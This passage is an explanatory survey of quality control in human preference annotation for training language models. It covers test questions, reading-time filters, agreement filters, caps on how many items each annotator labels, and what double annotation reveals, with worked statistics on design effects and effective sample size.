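Many campaigns use a worker's past approval rate as an easy substitute for checking the work. Xu and Malkin required a rate above 98 per cent on both platforms, and at least 100 approved tasks on MTurk, yet the share of workers suspected of using a language model was ten times higher on MTurk. An approval rate measures how often earlier clients accepted a worker's answers, and clients who can't recognise machine-written answers will accept them.

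The rule also shuts out newcomers, who have no record. A skill test can instead exclude competent people who read slowly in their second language, and people who understood the items but do not share the organisers' taste. As with OpenAI's screening, a short test will also fail some good candidates by chance.

### Test questions

A test question is an item with a known answer that the organiser mixes in with the ordinary ones. Unlike a qualification task, it can catch an annotator who starts well and later stops paying attention. An attention check is a simpler version that tells the annotator which answer to give.

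Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared the two kinds of test item. They recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and asked each to choose the safer of two responses on seven ordinary items and two test items. Half of the annotators saw two real test questions, which the researchers had selected because a reward model's confidence in the answer exceeded 99.99 per cent. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both test items right earned a bonus of half that amount. The task description explained these terms in advance.

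The researchers then checked the seven ordinary items against the dataset's existing labels:

| Kind of test item | Accuracy of those who got both right | Accuracy of those who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who failed a real test question did worse on the rest of the work, by a little under one item in seven. Liu and colleagues conclude that real test questions separate good annotators from poor ones better than added instructions do, but there is too little data to support that. With 45 people in each half and seven items per person, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two gaps by five points or more, and the observed difference is 4.1.

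One of the attention checks also has a flaw. The researchers put the added sentence at the end of the user's prompt, and in one of the two published items it told annotators to select the more harmful response. Anyone who followed the main instruction to choose the safer response would have failed. This may have put some careful people in the wrong group and narrowed the gap.

The experiment cannot show whether the bonus improved anyone's work, because all 90 annotators could earn it. Testing that would require a third group with no bonus. The researchers also kept only ordinary items on which a reward model strongly favored the existing label. These items were fairly easy, so the results don't show how well test questions predict care on contested ones.

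Two test questions are too few for a decision about one person. Suppose a careful annotator answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and someone clicking at random gets half of them right. If one mistake means exclusion, two questions let through a quarter of the random clickers and remove about 10 per cent of the careful annotators. Ten questions let through only one random clicker in a thousand but remove 40 per cent of the careful annotators. Allowing two mistakes in ten works much better, removing about 1 per cent of the careful annotators and letting through 5 per cent of the random clickers.

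Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions. Their mathematical model explains why even that leaves some doubt. If annotators worked equally hard whatever the rules, adding questions would quickly make the result almost certain. But someone who knows that a long test is accurate can ease off until they are only just good enough to pass, and people close to the pass mark are the hardest to classify. In the model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result for n questions then falls only in proportion to

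$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 10 questions to 100 therefore reduces the variance by a factor of about 4.5.

The answer key has to be right as well. Liu and colleagues use a reward model to pick the items whose answers look most certain, and suggest that experts check the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded label for more than 90 per cent of its most certain items. That still leaves room for many bad questions, so the expert check is needed. An annotator who disagrees with a wrong answer in the key has not made a mistake. The key may also reflect the reward model's biases, in which case the test will favour people who share them.

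Attention checks can catch some annotators who rely on a language model, even though models can answer most of these checks. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67 per cent of suspected model users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91 per cent of the others. The suspected users probably used the model for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. Someone who gives every question to a model would pass.

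### Time limits and how people read

A minimum time is easy to apply and catches people who answer faster than anyone could read. Careful annotators do not always read the whole item, so a minimum set at the full reading time could flag some of them too.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people on Prolific read preference items. They used 1,000 items from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had three people judge each one. The screen blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's movements showed roughly what each person read and for how long.

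Annotators skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, even though the rejected responses were slightly shorter. The skipped words were mostly near the end. The researchers suggest that people recognise the weaker response early and see no need to finish it. In about half of the trials, annotators reread some of the text, most often in the response they ended up choosing.

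Annotators who disagreed had read about as much as those who agreed, covering 57 per cent of the words compared with 58 per cent. (Nobody comes close to 100 per cent on this measure, because the pointer barely rests on words such as "the".) This suggests that stopping early is a normal way to make the judgment, at least on short conversational items. Stopping early may still be unsafe, since two annotators who both stop halfway can agree and miss the same error in the last line.

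A time filter should therefore have a low minimum. The average item in the study had 356 words, which take 89 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who reads the prompt, all of the better response and half of the worse one needs about 73 seconds, so a minimum of 89 would discard their judgment. A minimum of 20 seconds would exclude only people who had time to read fewer than 80 words, which is less than the average prompt. If the end of a response matters, as it does with code or a calculation, the organiser can ask a question about the last few lines. De Langis and colleagues recommend something similar.

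An upper time limit catches people who leave in the middle of an item, but it causes more trouble. Annotators who disagreed had read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. They were also more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, which looks like indecision. Discarding slow judgments would therefore tend to remove difficult items and overstate how much annotators agreed. It would also penalize people who read in a second language or use a screen reader. The difference in speed is only 7 per cent, which is far too small to judge an individual by.

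The mouse interface limits how well these numbers generalize. Moving a pointer over blurred text is slower than ordinary reading, and some participants in a pilot complained about it. The researchers also left out the longest tenth of the items, where skipping is probably most common. So the study is a better guide to the order in which people read than to the minimum reading time a filter should use.

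A minimum completion time would not have singled out the suspected model users in Xu and Malkin's survey. The suspected model users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the other participants. The difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that people who use a model finish suspiciously fast.

### Agreement filters

An agreement filter scores annotators by how often they give the same answer as others and drops those with the lowest scores. It requires more than one person to label the same items but needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for preference data.

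Filters that score annotators by their agreement with others work well against people who click at random. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three such filters on their two datasets and found that real spammers rarely click at random. Most gave answers similar to everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer nearly every time, which scores fairly well whenever that answer is common.

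On the MTurk survey, no cutoff separated genuine annotators from spammers more accurately than keeping everybody, which classifies 81 per cent of people correctly. On DICES-350, two of the filters did better than keeping everybody as long as they removed fewer than 10 per cent of annotators, and they did best when they removed 2 to 4 per cent. When the filters removed more than about 5 per cent, they moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. This evidence comes from only two datasets, neither of which involved comparing two responses, but there is reason to expect the same in preference annotation.

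Take a pool of 100 people who compare a short response with a detailed one on every item. On half of the items one response is clearly better, and careful annotators pick it 90 per cent of the time. On the other half the two are equally good and the choice is a matter of taste. Of the careful annotators, 75 like short responses and 15 like detailed ones, and each group follows its taste 80 per cent of the time. The remaining 10 people click at random. The filter compares everyone with the majority answer:

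| Annotators | Number | Match on clear items | Match on items of taste | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, prefer short | 75 | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Careful, prefer detailed | 15 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Random clickers | 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If everyone judges plenty of items, a cutoff of 60 per cent removes all the random clickers and nearly all the people who like detail. Among careful annotators, 70 per cent of judgments on items of taste favour the short response. The share is 68 per cent in the unfiltered data, so the random clickers changed it little, but it rises to 80 per cent after the filter. A reward model trained on the filtered judgments would learn a lead of 1.39 for the short response, whereas the careful annotators' preferences imply 0.85.

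An annotator who always clicks on the shorter response without reading either would stay in the pool. They match the majority on every item of taste and, if the shorter response is better half of the time, on half of the clear items, which gives them a score of 75 per cent.

Scoring people only on the clear items solves the problem in this example. The careful minority then scores 90 per cent and the clickers 50, so any cutoff in between separates them. In practice, this turns the agreement filter back into a set of test questions, and somebody has to decide which items are clear.

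Whether removing the minority is a mistake depends on which of Coyne's reasons the campaign has for counting judgments. It is a mistake if the organisers want to know what people prefer. If the annotators are standing in for designers who want short answers, removing the minority is the purpose of the filter, but the organisers should still compare annotators with the designers' own labels, since the majority may not share the designers' taste either. On questions of fact, removing the minority is a mistake whenever the minority knows more. If only three people in a pool notice that a response gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, an agreement filter counts against those three.

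Researchers can try to tell a real minority from spam with statistical methods that estimate each group's opinion separately. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes one such method and tests it on simulated data. The method needed more judgments per item to recover the opinion of a smaller minority. When a group makes up a tenth of the pool and each item gets three judgments, 73 per cent of items receive none from that group.

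### Manual review of a sample

A reviewer who rereads some of an annotator's work can catch problems that no score will show, such as a consistent misreading of the instructions. Review works best when annotators must write a short reason, because a click alone reveals little about how they chose.

Reviewers are only moderately good at spotting machine-written text. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers judged which answers came from a language model. Of the participants they suspected, 80 per cent had also copied and pasted suspiciously or admitted to using a model. Another 11 participants showed at least one of those signs, but the researchers judged their answers to be human. Polished writing also counts against honest people, because a reviewer can't tell whether a model wrote the answer or only corrected its grammar.

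Small samples can miss careless work. If an annotator answers a tenth of the items carelessly, ten judgments drawn at random will include no careless ones about a third of the time. Reviewers also do harm when they require annotators to match the reviewers' choices. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on summaries only 73 per cent of the time. If an annotator matched a reviewer at that rate and had to match on at least nine items out of ten, they would fail about four times out of five. It is fairer to ask whether a careful person could have made the judgment, and to exclude someone only when many of their judgments fail that standard.

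Mistakes in any of these checks also cost workers money. Of the 44 researchers who had seen model-written answers, 39 per cent rejected the submissions and 39 per cent blocked the workers. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, including those they suspected. With error rates like these, it is better to pay everyone who is not caught plainly cheating, because the organiser can still leave doubtful judgments out of the data.

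## How many items one person should label

A campaign can admit hundreds of annotators and still get most of its judgments from a handful, because some people annotate for an afternoon and others for months. Organisers can prevent this by capping the number of judgments they accept from each person. A small group costs less to train and supervise than a large one, but the data then depends on a few people's habits and tastes, and even a very large dataset may reveal little about the other annotators' preferences.

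### How work concentrates

In Anthropic's 2022 campaign, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 per cent of the early data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains that the team therefore vetted only the busiest workers, by reading their conversations, and listed the good ones to keep for the rest of the project. The project's first dataset had 86,000 comparisons. If the 20 people supplied 80 per cent of those, each made about 3,400 on average.

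The payment method probably contributed. Bai and colleagues hired people on MTurk, which pays by the task, and on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. They found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, but the MTurk workers were much faster and produced most of the data.

OpenAI had 56 contractors provide data for WebGPT, a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, and five of them provided about half of it. The contractors wrote example answers and compared the model's answers, and each task took 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, half of the roughly 28,000 tasks would have taken those five people about 500 hours each. Annotators shared the work more evenly in Meta's Community Alignment dataset, where the median annotator held 26 conversations and the busiest held 249.

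### What models learn from the busiest annotators

The best-known experiments on concentration are in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019). The paper studied three datasets that researchers use to train and test language models. In all three, annotators wrote the text themselves. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions about science, and for CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

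| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Written by the busiest annotator | Written by the five busiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 17.1% | 70% |

An annotator's wording habits can correlate with the right answer. If one annotator tends to put "never" into her contradictions, a model can learn to look for that word instead of comparing the two sentences. It will then do better on a test she helped write than on sentences from anyone else.

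Geva and colleagues first tested whether identifying the writer of each example improves a model's accuracy. They trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, on each dataset with and without the writer's identifier added to every example. The identifier raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA, from 53.6 to 55.3 on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

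A model normally gets no annotator identifier, so the researchers also tested whether it could identify the writer from the text. They trained BERT to attribute each example to one of the five most productive annotators or to "other". They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of a person's examples the model finds with how often its attributions to that person are correct. A perfect score is 1. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five annotators and was 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 per cent of OpenBookQA. For MNLI, every score was below 0.5. F1 was generally higher for annotators who had written more examples.

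Finally, the researchers held out everything written by a group of five less productive annotators, trained models on the rest, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups they tried. On the other two datasets, it was lower for some groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, and higher for others.

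The held-out sets were small. In OpenBookQA they had about 44 to 131 questions each, and repeated runs varied by several points. Still, all five OpenBookQA results showed large falls, which is hard to attribute to chance. The CommonsenseQA results are much weaker evidence, because repeated runs there varied by about as much as the differences being measured.

A fall in accuracy could also mean that the unseen annotators wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out the work of one very productive annotator at a time, then moved 10, 20 or 30 per cent of it into the training set, removing other examples to keep the size constant. If the questions were just harder, they should have stayed hard after this change. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, however, accuracy rose quickly by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five annotators, so the model was learning something about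 the individual writer. On MNLI it hardly moved. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI is more robust because it is much larger and less dominated by a few people, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

They recommend that dataset builders take the test examples from different annotators than the training examples. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) report in *Cascading Biases* that they replicated the poor performance on unseen annotators with reading-comprehension questions, and that it was worse when the training examples came from people who took mental shortcuts, such as copying phrases from the passage.

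### Whether this carries over to preference judgments

These annotators wrote text, whereas preference annotators usually only choose between texts that a language model has written. Their choices don't affect the wording, so if software assigns items at random, a reward model learns a mix of everyone's preferences, weighted by how many judgments each person gave. Having a few people give most of the judgments therefore changes the preference the model learns, but it doesn't create the hidden cues that Geva and colleagues found.

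Anthropic's campaign is an exception, because its crowdworkers also wrote the user's side of each conversation. A reward model could in principle learn to associate a productive worker's prompts with the kind of replies she prefers. A test set drawn from the same 20 people's conversations would not reveal the problem.

For preference data, the InstructGPT experiment that left out one group of labelers at a time is close to a test on unseen annotators. The reward models' accuracy fell by 2.8 points, much less than on OpenBookQA, but guessing gets half of all comparisons right, so they lost about an eighth of their accuracy above chance.

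Researchers at the participant platform Prolific tried something similar to adding an identifier. They were predicting which of two responses a rater would choose, and they got about a third of the choices wrong. Giving a language model the rater's past reasoning changed accuracy by about a percentage point. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in showing that models cannot predict them. If the result holds, knowing the individual helps only a little on average, but it could still help a great deal on the minority of items that depend on taste.

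Researchers who record which annotator made each judgment can run the unseen-annotator test on their own data by holding out all of some people's judgments and comparing the result with that from a random split.

### What concentration does to an estimate

Suppose the organisers want to know how often their annotators choose the longer of two responses. They record a 1 when an annotator picks the longer response and a 0 otherwise, and take the average. For annotator j on item i, the record can be split into three parts:

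$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the rate for the whole pool, a is this annotator's own rate minus μ, and e is everything else, such as the effect of the particular item. Let σ² be the total variance of a single judgment. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of that variance that comes from differences between annotators, so a has variance ρσ² and e has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

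Now let J annotators give m judgments each, all on different items. Each person's e values partly cancel out over her m judgments, but her a is the same every time, so only more people can average it away. The variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\rho\sigma^2}{J} + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{Jm} = \frac{\sigma^2}{Jm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction before the bracket is the variance that the same number of unrelated judgments would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated judgments that would be equally informative.

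When workloads differ, an annotator with m_j judgments puts her personal deviation into the total m_j times, which adds m_j² times its variance. Working through the same steps gives

$$D = 1 + \left(\frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{\sum_j m_j} - 1\right)\rho$$

The sum of the squared workloads divided by the total workload replaces m. This ratio is the expected workload of the person who made a randomly chosen judgment. If one person gives 90 judgments and another gives 10, the average workload is 50, but the ratio is 82 because most judgments come from the busier person.

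In this example, two campaigns each collect 100,000 judgments, and ρ is 0.02. If annotators as a group pick the longer response half the time, their individual rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The differences between people are then modest, with about two-thirds of annotators picking the longer response between 43 and 57 per cent of the time.

| | Concentrated campaign | Even campaign |
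|---|---|---|
| Workloads | 20 people give 4,000 each, 400 give 50 each | 500 people give 200 each |
| Sum of squares divided by sum | 3,210 | 200 |
| Design effect | 65.2 | 4.98 |
| Effective sample size | about 1,530 | about 20,080 |
| Margin of error on a 50% rate | 2.5 points | 0.7 points |

The concentrated campaign collected 100,000 judgments, but they provided only about as much information on this question as 1,530 independent judgments would have. Calculating the design effect from the average workload of 238 would miss the problem, since it gives only 5.7 instead of about 65.

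As one person labels more items, her effective number of judgments approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is 50 in this example. Her first 50 judgments are worth about 25 unrelated ones, and her first 200 are worth about 40. All 4,000 are worth about 49, so the last 3,800 add only about 9.

The concentrated campaign would therefore estimate the pool's rate better if it discarded four-fifths of its data and kept only the judgments of the 400 occasional annotators, which have an effective sample of about 10,100. A less wasteful remedy is to calculate each person's rate separately and weight it by that person's effective contribution, 49 for a heavy annotator and 25 for an occasional one. This raises the effective sample to about 11,090. Weighting can recover much of the lost precision after collection if the campaign kept annotator identifiers, but the organisers have still paid for tens of thousands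 of judgments that barely improved the estimate.

All of this applies to estimating a tendency across the pool, such as a liking for long answers or the rate at which people prefer one model to another, not to predicting how accurate a reward model will be. A reward model has to learn thousands of distinctions between responses, and 4,000 judgments from one person can cover 4,000 different items. On whether a sum is right, careful people rarely differ, so ρ is close to zero and one person's judgments are nearly as useful as a crowd's.

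The value of ρ thus depends on the kind of item as well as the pool of annotators. In the earlier example, 75 careful annotators like short responses and 15 like detailed ones. Their ρ is about 0.24 on items that are a matter of taste, which would reduce the concentrated campaign's effective sample to about 130. When one response is clearly better, ρ is zero because both groups pick that response equally often.

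The figure of 0.02 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) state in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF annotators. Their example applies the same formula to a different kind of cluster, groups of 200 raters who work under shared conditions, such as the same vendor and schedule. If 1,000 raters give one judgment each and ρ within a group is 0.1, the design effect is 20.9 and the effective sample is only 48. Capping judgments per person cannot help here because each rater gives only one, so the organisers would have to recruit from more vendors or places.

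A campaign that assigns items at random could estimate ρ between its annotators. If 500 people judged 200 items each and had identical tastes, chance alone would give their personal rates a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If ρ were 0.02, the standard deviation would be about 7.9 points, and the difference would be easy to detect with 500 people.

### Three kinds of cap

The simplest cap is a fixed number for the whole campaign. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, a study of which errors annotators notice in model responses, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) let each person take part up to 200 times. Malaviya and colleagues asked each person for at most eight batches of four questions, and collected 1,225 questions from 73 people, or about 17 each.

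A cap can also be a share of the work. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) let no crowdworker label more than 20 per cent of the tweets in a task. Two workers labelled each tweet, so one person could supply at most 10 per cent of the labels, and each task needed at least ten people.

The third kind is a daily quota. Toloka, a data-labelling company, supported a preference dataset for a 2025 research competition. Butenko, the annotation lead, writes in *Modeling human preference* that each annotator could receive at most 30 tasks a day. The stated purpose was to prevent bias, since some people were completing far more tasks than others. In the dataset's paper, *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues report that 15 annotators completed an average of 87 tasks each,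 which would take three days at 30 tasks a day. The quota could slow the busiest annotators, but over a few weeks one of them could still have done a large part of the 1,242 comparisons.

To compare the three, suppose a campaign needs 100,000 judgments over 50 working days, everyone works up to the limit, and ρ is again 0.02:

| Cap | Most that one person can give | Fewest annotators needed | Effective sample size |
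|---|---|---|---|
| 200 in total | 200 | 500 | about 20,080 |
| 30 a day | 1,500 | 67 | about 3,230 |
| 10% of all judgments | 10,000 | 10 | about 500 |

A fixed limit on items per person keeps the design effect constant, so doubling the campaign doubles the effective sample. Under a share cap, each person's allowance grows with the campaign. Ten people could supply a million judgments under a 10 per cent cap, and the effective sample would still be about 500. A share cap makes more sense for a small task. Gilardi and colleagues' largest set had 2,382 tweets, so their limit was 476 per worker.

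Under a daily quota, the total one person can label depends on how long the campaign lasts. A quota is therefore poorly suited to the purpose Butenko gives, although it may work well against tiredness. Organisers who want to limit both tiredness and each person's total contribution can combine a daily quota with a fixed total.

Any cap applies to an account, so it only works if each person has just one. A low cap also gives people who want more work a reason to open a second account, and duplicate accounts are already a problem in open pools.

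### The case against a low cap

Every new annotator needs training before giving usable judgments. In the Toloka campaign, each of the 15 annotators completed five training tasks, 75 in total, and received detailed feedback on every one. If the organisers had capped everyone at ten comparisons, they would have needed 125 people and 625 training tasks, which is half the number of comparisons they wanted.

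The design effect makes it possible to weigh this cost against the benefit of having more people. Suppose that training one annotator costs as much as F judgments. The workload that gives the largest effective sample for the money is

$$m = \sqrt{F \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If training a person costs as much as 25 judgments and ρ is 0.02, the best workload is 35 judgments per person. Compared with that workload, each unit of effective sample costs about 1.4 times as much at 10 judgments per person, nearly twice as much at 200, and 28 times as much at 4,000. If training costs as much as 400 judgments, the best workload rises to 140. Training costs are therefore a good reason to avoid caps of a few items, but they do not justify thousands of judgments per person in a campaign meant to measure what its annotators prefer. A campaign that mainly collects correct answers to factual questions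 has a lower ρ and can reasonably use larger workloads.

Supervision is also easier with fewer people. Anthropic's researchers could vet most of their early data by reading the work of 20 people. If 500 people had contributed equally, the researchers would have had to read the work of 400 to cover the same share. They also invited the workers they kept to a shared chat channel. When those workers pointed out that conversations with one of the models were slower, the company raised their pay. Such contact would be hard to maintain with a workforce that changes every few days.

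A low cap also makes it harder to assess individual annotators. Liu and colleagues recommended between a few tens and a hundred test questions per annotator. If one item in ten is a test question, a cap of 50 items allows only five test questions, and a cap of 200 allows 20. A low cap makes estimates of personal taste less precise too. If an annotator picks the longer response half the time, the margin of error on that rate is 14 percentage points after 50 judgments, 7 after 200 and 3 after 1,000.

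Developers who want a model to adapt to individual users need to know how tastes vary between people. Many judgments from the same person help with that, though it is uncertain how much. Prolific tried using a rater's past reasoning and gained very little, but it tested one method on one company's data.

A campaign can set different caps for different annotators. For example, 50 trusted annotators could make 1,000 judgments each and 250 others could make 200 each, for 100,000 in total. With ρ at 0.02, the effective sample would be about 7,700, well below the 20,080 from equal workloads but five times as large as in the concentrated case. The organisers would also know 50 people's habits in some detail. They should choose those 50 from different parts of the pool, since they supply half of the data.

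### Practice, fatigue and drift

The calculations so far assume that an annotator judges the last item the same way as the first. But she may improve with practice, tire during a long session, or change her standard over weeks. The right limits depend on which of these changes occurs.

The main reason to let people keep labeling is practice. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved as the project went on, but they were also selecting workers during that time, so the average could have risen even if no individual got better. Butenko describes a stream of questions early in the Toloka campaign, such as how human-like a response could be before it became too human-like. The team refined its guidelines in response, so later judgments could differ from earlier ones because the instructions had changed. Neither account measures how much an individual learns,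 but both suggest that the first few judgments don't predict the later ones well. If a cap were so low that everyone left while still learning the rules, the dataset would consist of beginners' work.

People cite the evidence on fatigue more confidently than it warrants. *Human preferences and when “too helpful” becomes a problem*, an article from Mindrift, the company whose annotators worked on the Toloka dataset, claims that the daily limit helped reduce fatigue and bias, but it reports no measurement of either effect. Butenko puts the average task at 10 to 15 minutes, so a limit of 30 tasks allows five to seven and a half hours of work a day, which gives little protection against tiredness.

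OpenAI surveyed its WebGPT contractors and found that most enjoyed the work, though a sizeable minority found it repetitive, which doesn't mean they judged badly. The survey covered only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so it missed anyone who quit sooner. Malaviya and colleagues considered whether fatigue or the difficulty of the passage leads annotators to take shortcuts, but they found no simple way to predict when this happens. Their annotators had little chance to tire, since the researchers asked them for at most 32 questions.

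How fatigue affects the data depends on what tired annotators do. If they click at random, they pull every measured preference towards 50 per cent. If they start to favour whichever response is quicker to read, they add a preference for short answers that they don't have when rested. A cap on the total number of items per person doesn't prevent either problem, because someone can still label 200 short items in one day. A daily limit or a compulsory break addresses fatigue more directly.

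What people have recently read or done can also change their judgments. Anthropic measured smaller differences between some of its models in later tests than in an earlier experiment. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but add that the crowdworkers might have come to expect more after talking mostly to better models. Hosking and colleagues found a related effect within a single task. When people first checked responses for a list of errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list. The researchers had expected such interactions and let each person do only one type of annotation. A campaign whose annotators move between tasks might need a similar rule, however few items each person labels.

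Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize a more specific form of drift, in which long exposure to distressing material under poor working conditions changes an annotator's mood, attention and ability to regulate her emotions while she works. They hypothesize that strained annotators come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain could come from the preference items themselves, if users write about abuse or suicide, or from other work, since the same people may label violent content for another project.

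They show why a large dataset would not remove this effect. If a fraction f of the judgments come from people in a changed state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a comforting response by δ, the recorded preference shifts by fδ, however many judgments the campaign collects. For example, if a fifth of the judgments are affected and the change is 15 points, a true rate of 50 per cent appears as 53 per cent, and a reward model that fits the data exactly scores the comforting response 0.12 higher.

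Training can enlarge the effect. When developers train a language model to earn higher rewards, they usually add a penalty that keeps it close to its starting version. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a lead of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, a lead of 0.12 would multiply those odds by about 3.3.

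The arithmetic is sound, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that its inputs are invented for illustration. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from preference ranking. The effect could also run the other way, since an exhausted person might lose patience with long, comforting replies and choose the brisk one. Still, a developer could test the hypothesis. If it is right, an annotator's preference for validating responses should grow with exposure to distressing items, even after controlling for topic, model version and instructions. If preferences stay stable under those controls, the hypothesis loses support.

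If the hypothesis is right, capping distressing items would help more than capping all items. No cap would help if the strain comes from a job the organisers don't know about.

Records of past work cannot fully answer any of these questions, because people who stay for thousands of items differ from those who leave after fifty, and the models they judge improve over the same period. Organizers could instead randomly assign annotators to a low or a high daily quota, keeping the items and the total the same for both groups. If ρ is 0.02, about 110 people in each group, judging 200 items each, would usually be enough to detect a shift of three percentage points.

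## Double annotation: what a second judgment shows

A second judgment on an item costs about as much as a first judgment on a new one. In OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts, most comparisons therefore went to a single labeler. Organisers who pay for a second judgment use it to measure how far annotators agree, look for mistakes, decide which items need a third judgment, or record that people want different things. These uses require conflicting treatments of items on which two people disagree.

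### One disputed summary

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparison that divided its labelers. They compared two summaries of a woman's account of her anxiety about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B says she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers consider A inaccurate, since she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but incomplete. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

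Suppose only two of the seven had judged this item and they disagreed, as 12 of the 21 possible pairs would have. An organiser measuring agreement counts one mismatch and leaves both judgments alone. One looking for errors has a reviewer check whether the person who chose A missed the inaccuracy. One who needs a single label asks a third person. The majority of three labelers drawn at random from the seven would pick A 63 per cent of the time, so the label would depend heavily on who was free. An organiser who wants to record disagreement keeps both judgments.

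When two judgments of an item conflict, either the item is contested or someone made a mistake, and the judgments alone don't show which. Two matching judgments are also weaker evidence of consensus than they seem. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an item from the same dataset on which 22 labelers split 11 to 11. Two of those labelers chosen at random would have agreed 48 per cent of the time.

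### What two and three judgments add

Suppose each item has two possible answers, one of them right, and each annotator independently picks the right one 75 per cent of the time. Two annotators are both right on 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25 per cent of items, and both wrong on 6.25 per cent. They therefore agree on 62.5 per cent of items, and 90 per cent of the answers they agree on are right.

On the other 37.5 per cent, one annotator is right and the other is wrong. If the organiser picks one of the two answers at random, half of these labels will be right, which brings the total back to 75 per cent. Double annotation alone therefore separates a more reliable group of items from a less reliable one, but does not improve the labels.

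A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84$$

The organiser can get the same 84 per cent with fewer judgments, 2.375 per item on average, by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. All of the improvement is on the disputed items, where the share of correct labels rises from 50 to 75 per cent. These labels are still less reliable than those on which the first two annotators agreed, and a dataset that stores only the final label does not show which items were disputed.

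In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA had at least three people score each response and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, so about one in five needed the extra two.

### OpenAI's test of a three-person majority

Stiennon and colleagues compared the labelers' choices with their own on items that several labelers had judged. A single labeler matched the researchers 72 per cent of the time, and the most common answer of three labelers did so 77 per cent of the time. The majority should have reached 81 per cent if the researchers were always right and the labelers erred independently.

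Part of the shortfall may come from the researchers' own inconsistency. They agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, though on a different subset of the data. If their errors were also independent, each researcher would be right about 84 per cent of the time, and even a perfect labeler would match a researcher only that often. The labelers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, each labeler would be right about 83 per cent of the time and a majority of three about 92 per cent, so the majority would match a researcher on 79 per cent of items. Stiennon and colleagues give no margin of error for their 77 per cent, so the two-point difference from 79 per cent may be chance.

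On this reading, a five-point rise in agreement with researchers corresponds to a larger rise in accuracy. But agreement could also rise with no gain in accuracy. The project trained its labelers to choose as the researchers did and kept only those who passed a threshold for speed and agreement. If both groups shared a blind spot, a majority vote would reproduce it more consistently, and agreement would go up. Agreement with researchers measures success only if the annotators' job is to extend the researchers' judgment, a role Coyne calls extension.

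The researchers also settled conflicts by discussing comparisons with each other, which raised their agreement to about 95 per cent. Some of that rise probably came from noticing errors and some from persuasion, but the figure doesn't show how much came from each.

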